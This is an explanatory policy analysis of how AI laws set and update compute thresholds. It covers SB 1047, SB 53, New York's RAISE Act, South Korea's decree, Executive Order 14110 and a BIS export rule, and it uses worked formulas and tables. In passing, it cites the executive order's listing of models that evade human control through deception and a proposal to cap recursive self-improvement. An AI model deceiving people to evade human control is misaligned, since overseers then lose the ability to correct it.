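The update clause came from the Assembly committee, which gave reasons for both lowering and raising the threshold. Better training data and model designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of critical harm, and the threshold would then need to fall. Models trained with 10^26 operations might instead prove harmless, and in five years testing them rigorously might make no sense when developers were training others with 10^27 to 10^29. Raising the threshold would then keep the regulator from being overwhelmed.

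The Legislature's final text of SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating two compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. One threshold was for training a new model and the other was for fine-tuning an existing covered model. The agency would have had to ensure that the definition of a covered model reflected technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and that it applied to models that posed a "significant risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm.

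That last phrase had changed since June, when the committee's version referred to models posing "the greatest risk". The earlier wording suits a frontier-relative threshold, because it covers only the most dangerous models of their time. The final wording fits the fixed-capability aim better, because a model can pose a significant risk even if many others are more dangerous. It therefore gave the agency a stronger legal reason to lower the threshold when a given capability required less compute to train.

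The agency also had to take three things into account:

- the compute used to train covered models that someone had identified as reasonably likely to cause or materially enable critical harm
- similar thresholds in federal law, regulations or guidance
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

The first item concerns only covered models, but the best evidence for lowering a threshold would come from a dangerous model below it. The agency could still have considered such a model under the broader heading of technological developments. The bill could also have provided a little information about these models by protecting employees of covered developers who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if that model was not covered.

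A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. The governor, with the state Senate's consent, would have appointed five members: one from industry, one from open-source development, and one specialist each in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the defence of critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. No member could have had a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

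If the agency missed the first deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a regulation. This would have prevented a gap in the rules, but the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 if the agency was slow or the board withheld its approval.

Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill put no "requirements or guardrails" on changes to the threshold, while the committee described the regulator's discretion as "considerably constrained". The bill did set criteria for changes, but they were broad and did not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. The firmest limit was the $100 million cost floor. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that the agency could change the compute thresholds but not the monetary ones, and the committee had explained in June that only the legislature could change the floor.

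### Why lowering the number might have changed nothing

A training run had to meet two conditions. Let T be the agency's number, C the cost floor in dollars and p the market price of one operation. A run of N operations is covered if N is greater than T and its cost, p × N, is greater than C. The second condition is the same as N being greater than C/p. Since both must hold, the effective threshold is the larger of the two:

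effective threshold = max(T, C/p)

Suppose $1 buys 10^18 operations. The $100 million cost floor then corresponds to 10^26 operations, the bill's original compute threshold. If the agency lowered that threshold to 10^25, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed it but cost only $50 million, so the law would not cover it. Every other run between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would also cost too little, so the tenfold cut would not bring any more models under the law.

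If the price then halved, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations. The effective threshold would double without any decision by the agency, and the agency could not lower it again.

Estimates made in 2024 were close to this example. Mowshowitz cited rough calculations by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. The table shows what lowering the threshold would have achieved at these prices and at three illustrative prices.

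| Price of 10^18 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Effective threshold if T is 10^26 | Effective threshold if T is 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (illustrative) | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| $1.10 (Clark, A100 chips) | 9.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 (illustrative) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $0.70 (Clark, lower estimate) | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
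| $0.50 (illustrative) | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

Lowering the compute threshold has an effect only in the first two rows, where compute is relatively expensive, and even there the cost floor cancels most of the reduction. At Clark's lower estimate, the compute needed to reach the cost floor already exceeded the 10^26 threshold before the legislature passed the bill.

The cost floor would not have blocked an increase. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the agency could have raised T to 10^27 and exempted every model trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations. So although the clause allowed changes in either direction, the cost floor could leave the agency able to move the effective threshold only upward.

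The $100 million floor would also have risen each year with California's consumer price index, starting in 2026. At 3% annual inflation, it would have reached about $109 million after three adjustments. Cheaper compute would probably have raised the effective threshold much more. If the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years, roughly the past rate mentioned earlier, $100 million that bought 10^26 operations at the start would buy 2.8 × 10^26 after three years. If efficiency tripled each year, the early performance test would by then have covered models trained with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations or more. The final bill's effective threshold would have been about 76 times as high, before adjusting the floor for inflation.

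This could have left the agency with a duty it could not fulfill. If it found that models trained with 10^25 operations posed a significant risk of critical harm, it would have had to make the definition apply to them, but it could not have done so if they cost less than $100 million to train. The committee foresaw a similar problem. It wrote that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold itself if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of critical harm.

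A fixed cost floor is useful because it keeps a law with expensive duties from reaching developers with small budgets, whatever a future agency decides. But a law that aims to cover a fixed level of capability must eventually reach some of those developers, so the legislature could not fully achieve both goals. It could have reduced the conflict by letting the agency lower the floor after finding a serious risk, or by keeping the performance test as an alternative to the price test.

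### The fine-tuning threshold

Under the bill's second threshold, a developer who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and took on the duties for it. According to the committee, the original developer remained responsible for versions fine-tuned with fewer operations. Lowering this threshold would therefore mainly have shifted responsibility from the original developer to the company that fine-tuned the model.

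The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much additional training. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, according to leaked specifications that the committee treated as only roughly reliable. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's training data was about 65 million times larger. A fine-tuning threshold at nearly a third of the 10^26 threshold was far above the amount of training that might make a safe model unsafe. The committee expected better evidence to show where the number should be.

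At first, the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and Andreessen Horowitz complained about this in its August letter. The firm also warned that the definition would soon cover many more models, noting that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. The count was misleading because that threshold applied only to additional training on a model that was already covered, not to the original training of those three.

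In mid-August, Wiener added a $10 million floor, below which fine-tuning projects would carry no obligations. No government agency could change it. Safe Secure AI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the floor as permanent protection for the open-source community, whose members often modify models that others have released.

The same formula applies to the fine-tuning threshold, but the agency would have had more room to lower it. At the illustrative price of $1 per 10^18 operations, $10 million buys 10^25 operations. The agency could have lowered the threshold from 3 × 10^25 to 10^25 with full effect, but any further cut would have changed nothing. If the price halved, the lowest effective threshold would be 2 × 10^25.

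### The veto and the replies to it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", but did not mention the yearly update, which the legislature had included for that purpose.

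His point about smaller models applies differently to two kinds of model. The first is the specialized model, such as the virus-protein software mentioned earlier. The early performance test would not have covered it because the test used benchmarks of general performance, and no reasonable update to the threshold would have covered it because training it could take very little compute. A law needs another criterion to cover such models.

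The other kind is a general-purpose model that matches the largest earlier models with much less compute. The performance test was well suited to these models, but the legislature had removed it by June. The update clause might have covered them too if the bill had no cost floor. So the objection is stronger against the final bill than against the version the Senate passed in May, in large part because of the amendment meant to protect startups. Newsom shared the concern behind that amendment. In the same message, he warned against curtailing innovation, which a law that covered many smaller models would have been more likely to do.

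Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* singled out the veto message's passage on smaller models and rejected the governor's preference for rules based on how people use a system. Mowshowitz argued that developers have to make a dangerous system safe while they are building it, because nobody can reliably enforce limits on what users later do with it. This is a good reason to regulate the development of highly capable models, but it does not determine which models a law should cover. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

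Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he offered to work with the legislature on another approach. A year later he signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047.

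## How do the frontier AI laws passed since then keep their thresholds current?

California's second attempt, Senate Bill 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, and changing it would take another law. A state department must review the threshold every year and advise the Legislature. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws. South Korea's national law leaves the threshold to a government decree, which is easier to amend than a statute.

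### Who SB 53 covers

The figure of 10^26 goes back to President Biden's executive order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, notes that US bills often use a high training threshold inspired by that order. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines three terms:

- A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification.
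- A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to.
- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

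This structure makes a lower threshold more useful than it would have been under SB 1047. That bill's $100 million cost floor applied to each training run, so cheaper runs would have been exempt whatever compute threshold the agency chose. SB 53's revenue test applies to the company instead. If the Legislature lowered the threshold to 10^25, a company with $1 billion in revenue would owe the full duties for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if the run cost very little. A startup with the same model would owe only the basic report, incident reporting and a few other duties. Lowering the threshold would therefore burden small developers much less than it would have under SB 1047.

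The disadvantage is that a small company with a dangerous model never has to meet the full duties, however low the compute threshold is. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations raised this objection, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with highly capable models. They wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size.

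SB 53 also has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but does not require it. The threshold therefore matters more in California than in the EU. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law even if it is the most capable in the world.

### The yearly review

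Section 22757.14 assigns the review to California's Department of Technology, which oversees the state's information technology projects. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the Department must assess recent evidence and recommend whether and how to update the three definitions so that they reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. It then reports to the Legislature.

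This is a periodic review combined with a duty to recommend. The Department could comply fully by recommending no change, and the Legislature does not have to respond. Over the threshold, at least, the Department's role is only advisory, though some commentary makes it sound more powerful. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, wrote that the Department "can update this definition", and Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) credits it with broader regulatory authority than New York's bill provided.

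The law states clearly that its definitions should follow the frontier. "Frontier model" should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", "frontier developer" should cover companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover the "well-resourced" ones. In its findings, the Legislature wrote that it wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it.

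In SB 53, the Legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law therefore leaves the aim of covering models at a fixed level of capability to later legislation.

In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the review partly on the ground that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but under the clause, the Department's task is to follow the frontier.

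The two aims already lead to very different thresholds for the first review, which is due 15 months after the governor signed the law. Suppose 10^26 was right for both aims at the start. With the largest training runs growing fivefold per year, a frontier-relative threshold would have risen to about 7.5 × 10^26. If efficiency tripled each year, a fixed-capability threshold would have fallen to about 2.5 × 10^25. The frontier-relative threshold would then be about 30 times the fixed-capability one.

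If the Department follows the wording of the law, it has a growing case for raising the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above it. *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes a projection of around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It would be hard to describe 200 models as the frontier. But an increase is not urgent, because the revenue test already spares smaller companies the heaviest duties, and covering too many models mostly means some extra reporting.

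As with the EU's threshold, efficiency gains could still justify a lower number if the aim is to cover the most advanced models of the day. If a company built one of the world's best models with 8 × 10^25 operations, the Department would have to recommend a lower threshold, or a second test that did not depend on compute.

### What the Department has to weigh

The law lists five considerations:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations or guidance. The Department must align its recommendation with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.
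2. The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can tell, before they start to train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them. Earlier is better.
4. How complicated it is to determine who is covered. Simpler is better.
5. Whether outsiders can check the answer.

The instruction on federal definitions could raise or lower California's threshold. The Department only has to take federal guidance into account, but it has to align with a federal law or regulation unless doing so would defeat the purpose of the state law. It could argue that this exception applies if Congress adopted a threshold so high that it excluded most frontier models.

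The last three considerations come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group compared possible thresholds by how early a developer can apply them, how easily anyone can measure them and whether outsiders can verify the result. According to passages the committee quoted, the group also advised policymakers to make it possible to update particular numbers and "to change the metrics altogether".

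These considerations favour a compute threshold over a capability test, which nobody can run before the model exists. The committee thought the Department could still recommend criteria based on capabilities, but such a recommendation would have to overcome the third consideration, and perhaps the fourth. For example, the Department could keep a compute threshold for early decisions and add a capability test for finished models that fell below it.

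Even training compute is hard for outsiders to verify. Curl points out that Alibaba, for example, did not disclose how much compute it used to train its Qwen models. Neither a regulator nor a company that builds on Qwen can be sure whether a model exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold to a level where many more models fall close to it would create more of these uncertain cases.

Unlike SB 1047's list, this one does not mention evidence that particular models are dangerous. The Department can consider such evidence only under its general duty to assess developments relevant to the law's purposes. Incident reports could provide such evidence, since the state's Office of Emergency Services may share them with other agencies. However, the Office's first annual summary of incidents is not due before January 1, 2027, the deadline for the Department's first recommendations.

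### How the Attorney General lost the power to change the number

Until late summer 2025, SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General change the threshold by regulation. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), includes the text. The original definition of "large developer" would have applied until January 1, 2027, and after that only if the Attorney General had not adopted a new one by regulation. The committee's commentary described the yearly update as a requirement, but under the bill's text the Attorney General "may adopt" regulations, so updating was optional.

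| | July 2025 text, with the committee's amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the definition | The Attorney General | The Department of Technology |
| What the reviewer does | May adopt a new definition each year | Must send recommendations each year |
| Who makes the change | The Attorney General | The Legislature |
| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models, except those it excluded as posing no material catastrophic risk | Only models above 10^26 operations |
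| Revenue test | $100 million | $500 million, for the full duties |
| Risk from smaller or less advanced developers | The Attorney General must report it and propose a response | A finding that more legislation may be needed |

The Attorney General could have issued a regulation replacing compute with tests based on capabilities or money, without the approval of a board like the one in SB 1047. But the definition had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier, and covering poorer or less advanced developers would have required a new law. If the Attorney General found that those developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the law would have required a prompt report to the Legislature.

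So even the stronger version would not have let an official keep the threshold matched to a fixed level of capability as the compute needed to reach it fell. It could have covered a rich company that reached the frontier with an efficient training run, but not a small company that reached the previous year's frontier at low cost.

By September, the sponsors had removed the power. The committee listed this among several changes "to address opposition concerns", along with the higher revenue test and the loss of independent audits. It did not record opponents' specific objections to the regulations. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise reported that the law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. Andreessen Horowitz had complained a year earlier that SB 1047 put no limits on changes to its threshold. An advisory report fully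 addresses that complaint because it cannot itself change the threshold.

With the change, a developer planning a large run does not risk having an official redefine the law partway through, and elected legislators decide who has to comply. These advantages are less convincing because the same amendments also made the threshold more important. Under the July text, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations also had duties for its smaller models, unless it could explain why they posed no material catastrophic risk. An efficient model from a leading company would therefore have been covered without any update to the threshold. The enacted law covers only models that themselves exceed the threshold, so each gain in efficiency lets a leading company move more of its capable models outside the law.

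The amendments also removed a standard for judging whether the compute threshold is out of date. An earlier draft contained a finding that 10^26 operations captured the current frontier and covered only developers who spent hundreds of millions of dollars on models. The committee struck that finding in July, and the enacted findings do not mention the number. If the finding had stayed in the law, anyone could have used it to show that the threshold no longer did what the Legislature had said it did.

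### Distilled and fine-tuned models

Changing the threshold would not solve the problem raised by some efficiency gains, such as those from distillation. SB 53 counts the compute used to train a model and later modify it, but does not expressly count the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model that a small "student" model imitates, or to produce the teacher's outputs. The EU's method does count the compute used to generate synthetic data.

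Suppose a large company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it for internal use, and releases a student model trained with 5 × 10^24. The teacher is a frontier model, so the company's risk plan must cover it, and the company must send the state summaries of any risk assessment of the teacher's internal use. The student took one-twentieth of the threshold compute to train. On the most natural reading, the company can release it without the report that SB 53 requires for a new frontier model, although the public can use the student and not the teacher.

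To cover this student model by lowering the threshold, the Legislature would have to set it below 5 × 10^24, which would also cover many ordinary models. Curl suggests that the Department may need to count the teacher's compute instead. He concedes that this blurs the distinction between models and that the teacher's compute can be hard to trace. Still, counting the teacher's compute is better targeted than a twentyfold cut, at least when the same company trains both models and has the records.

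Fine-tuning creates the opposite problem. Because the law adds later training to the original run, a company that slightly modifies someone else's openly released frontier model might count as a frontier developer. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. If a Qwen model exceeded 10^26 operations and Airbnb fine-tuned it for customer service, Airbnb could have the same duties as a leading AI company. But if the law ignored the original developer's compute, companies could build near-frontier products on open models with little oversight.

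Curl would count all the compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. The Department can recommend this change, since it reviews all three definitions. The change would also matter more if the Legislature lowered the threshold, because more open models would then exceed it and the law would accidentally cover more of the companies that adapt them.

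### The first review

The California Department of Technology collected public input through an online form, with a field for each of the three definitions and one for optional comments. Any individual or organization could respond, but the Department committed to reviewing only responses received before June 1, 2026. Its privacy notice allowed it to publish all responses with the senders' names.

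It does not appear to have published them by early December 2026, so it is unclear who answered or whether they wanted a higher or lower number. Positions from 2025 give some idea of how opinion is likely to divide. The trade associations opposed a test based on company size. Anthropic supported SB 53 and approved of its focus on large companies with the most powerful systems.

The first report is not due until January 1, 2027. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, lists a due date every January 1 through 2039 and no end date for the duty. The entry showed no report filed as of August 2026, and none appears to have come out since.

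The timetable leaves seven months between the end of public input and the deadline. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold that tracks a fixed capability should fall by almost half in that time. The Department can use its own newer evidence, but the Legislature would still need time afterward to pass a bill. An annual review can keep up reasonably well with changes in the largest training runs only if the Legislature acts on it regularly.

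The choice of threshold may soon matter more. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, recommended much stronger rules. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), these include baseline standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing, and state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The agency also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

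If the Legislature tied a shutdown power to SB 53's existing definition, an outdated threshold could leave the state unable to shut down an efficient model. Under the current law, the state would only miss a report. Reporting and shutdown need not use the same threshold. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, commended the working group for recognizing that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion. A shutdown power could reasonably cover any model that proved dangerous, since officials would by then have evidence of what it could do and would not need compute as a proxy.

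*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. It adds that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute also cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from such a model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. The $100 million test was a second condition that narrowed the bill's scope, although Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* presents it as an extension.

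The main test would have had the same flaw as SB 1047's. Once compute became cheap enough, lowering the threshold for the number of operations would have had no effect.

The distillation test addressed efficiency gains better than anything in SB 53. At the illustrative price of $1 per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24, so the bill could have covered a student model trained with a twentieth of the compute that the main test required. But it would have covered fewer small models as the price of compute fell. If the price halved, a student model would need 10^25 operations to reach $5 million. The test also applied only to distillation, so it would not have covered a developer that matched a frontier model by inventing a better training method, without copying another model's outputs.

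The June 2025 version of New York's act had no update clause, as the California committee noted in July and September when it compared the bill with SB 53. New York's legislature would have had to amend the law to change either the number of operations or the cost tests, and no official was required to advise it on changes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

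Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Michigan's proposed House Bill 4668 uses spending thresholds instead of a compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation, it would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Nobody would have to count operations, but the test would weaken both as chips get cheaper and as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the operations that a dollar buys double every two years, $5 million buys about 4.2 times as much effective compute each year. To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to lower the dollar figure faster than they would have to lower a compute threshold.

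### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, leaves its compute threshold to presidential decree. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks, and to monitor safety incidents, for AI systems whose total training compute exceeds that threshold. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds further conditions that a system must meet before these duties apply.

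The government can amend a presidential decree without a vote in the National Assembly, so it can lower the threshold when algorithms improve, or raise it when training runs grow, while the duties in the Act stay the same. Article 32 sets no date for these changes and does not specify whether they should raise or lower the threshold. California's law, by contrast, sets a fixed yearly date for the review but gives no official the power to act on the result.

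## Which US federal orders and bills, enacted or drafted, let officials change a threshold?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the US Commerce Department to set the federal compute thresholds for reporting and keep them up to date. This gave the Department a power that California's officials lack, but the Department had not changed the main figure of 10^26 operations when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An export rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have let a threshold rise automatically, but the Trump administration abandoned it. The main Senate bill of 2025 would let the Energy Secretary propose a new threshold, but only Congress could bring it into force.

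### The duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2(b) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), said that the Secretary of Commerce "shall define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but did not need their approval. Until Commerce defined its own conditions, three interim ones applied:

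- Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences, the threshold was 10^23.
- Owners of large computing clusters had to report them if the machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

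The clause required updates, but only loosely. "On a regular basis" suggests a routine, while "as needed" let the Secretary decide when a change was due. Like the EU's Article 51(3), the clause set no interval between updates.

The order indicated more clearly than the EU Act does which way the threshold should move. Commerce's conditions were supposed to identify "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined largely by dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons, automating the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. Because this definition does not compare a model with the best of its day, it supports the fixed-capability aim and therefore a lower threshold as training becomes more efficient.

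But the same definition required a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Better methods can fit a given ability into a smaller model, which would have fallen outside the definition if it was small enough. On a strict reading, Commerce could not have covered such a model by lowering the compute threshold, because the order itself set the size requirement.

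The biological threshold, a thousand times lower than the general one, could cover specialized models of the kind Newsom later mentioned in his veto of SB 1047, without covering every chatbot of the same size. Its weakness was that it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. If that meant more than half, a developer could have used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model on data that was 40% biological without meeting either condition. Commerce would have had to rewrite the biological condition to close that gap, because a modest change to either threshold would not have been enough.

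The cluster condition could have helped with efficient models because owners had to report a cluster whatever anyone trained on it. The government would therefore have known who could quickly train a capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of the threshold size performs 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days and 10^25 in about 28 hours, though real training takes longer. The cluster threshold would also have needed to fall over time. If efficiency tripled, a cluster a third as fast could produce the same capability in the same time.

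Section 4.2(c) created a second adjustable threshold, for cloud companies. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The Secretary had to determine which models qualified and "revise that determination as necessary and appropriate". Until then, a model qualified only if it used more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of roughly the size described above. If the Secretary had lowered only the number of operations, the rules would still have missed customers who trained more slowly on smaller clusters.

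### How Commerce proposed to use the power

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first collected the information through a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, companies would have notified BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer detailed questions from BIS.

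BIS kept the figure of 10^26 and left biological models to a separate survey, but it revised the cluster condition. Raising the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the requirement that all the machines be in one data center could have added others. BIS evidently thought it had the power to update the whole test, not just the numbers.

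It also proposed a rule for counting operations. Chips commonly multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, and BIS would have counted that step as two operations. A developer who counted it as one would have recorded a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 8 × 10^25, below the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, this factor of two equals about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress. An agency that can decide how operations are counted can therefore move a threshold substantially without changing the printed number.

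In the proposal, BIS expected the number of companies involved in advanced AI to grow, but added that updates to the technical conditions "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time". Only a higher threshold, or an otherwise narrower test, would have that effect. The remark is weak evidence of the direction BIS had in mind, because it comes from a passage certifying that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, where BIS had reason to stress how few companies it would cover. Elsewhere in the Federal Register notice, Commerce said only that it expected to update the conditions "based on technological advancements", which could mean raising or lowering the threshold.

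There was little pressure to raise the threshold at the time. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its model and cluster thresholds, and noted that developers had used fewer than 10^26 operations for all or virtually all existing models. The case for lowering the threshold was also unproven. If efficiency had tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen from 10^26 to about 3.9 × 10^25 operations between the order and the proposed rule. A model trained with the lower amount would have matched a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations, but probably nobody had built such a model by then. The reports were meant to help the government find out whether a model that capable met the order's definition of dangerous.

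The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. The revocation ended the interim thresholds, the duty to update them and the instruction to propose rules for cloud companies. It left in place the Defense Production Act, under which Commerce had claimed authority to collect the information. But Commerce was no longer instructed to use that authority on AI models, and no official had a duty to keep any threshold current. A president can quickly create an update duty by executive order, but the next president can remove both the duty and the threshold just as quickly.

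### The export rule that could only float upward

A week before the revocation, BIS issued a rule on exporting advanced chips and AI models. It required a license to send the weights of certain models to any other country if their developers kept those weights private. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, this control began at 10^26 operations, counting later stages of training as well as pre-training.

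The rule exempted published weights, which anyone can download. It also exempted a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than the developer of the most advanced published model, "allowing the scale to float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff put it. If O is the number of operations used to train that published model, then the control applied from:

threshold = max(10^26, O)

A second threshold covered companies that took a published model and trained it further. Their version was controlled only if the additional training exceeded the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of O. Both thresholds would have started to rise when O passed 10^26.

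| Operations used for the most advanced published model (illustrative) | Threshold for a closed model | Threshold for further training of a published model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

These changes would have taken effect without action by any official. The threshold depended on what developers chose to publish, so a single company could have raised it for the whole industry by releasing a very large model. The formula could not lower the threshold below 10^26, so BIS would have had to amend the rule to set a lower figure.

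A rising threshold suited the purpose of an export control. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS wrote that the risks of theft and diversion may be greatest at the "constantly advancing frontier of AI development". It wanted to delay the spread of each generation of models until people understood the risks better and had developed safeguards. Once anyone can download a model, requiring a license for an equally capable closed model protects very little, even if both are dangerous. This argument does not apply as well to reporting or safety duties, because a government may still want to know about a dangerous model, or require its developer to test it, when a similar one is already public.

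Efficiency gains would have exposed a flaw in the exemption. Suppose the most advanced published model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, and a company with better methods used 2 × 10^26 to train a closed model that outperformed it. The closed model would have been exempt under a test that counted operations. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) instead describes the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model. Under that test, the closed model would have remained under control. The two law firms may have been paraphrasing the same test, since BIS regarded training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance, although it would have been a poor proxy in this example.

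Gibson Dunn also expected BIS to raise the figure of 10^26 by amendment over time. BIS had revised technical limits before, tightening its 2022 controls on AI chips a year after introducing them. But in May 2025, before it had revised the limit for model weights and shortly before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that BIS said it would issue a replacement.

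### Proposals from 2024

Several proposals from the same period would have given Congress a more durable way to regulate advanced models. One was an action plan that Gladstone AI, a consultancy, wrote for the State Department. The plan included compute thresholds, but Gladstone described the numbers as examples and said the regulator should have broad freedom to set them. Officials could then have lowered a threshold as soon as they noticed an efficiency gain. They could also have raised it under industry pressure, and companies would have had little basis for predicting which models the regulator might cover.

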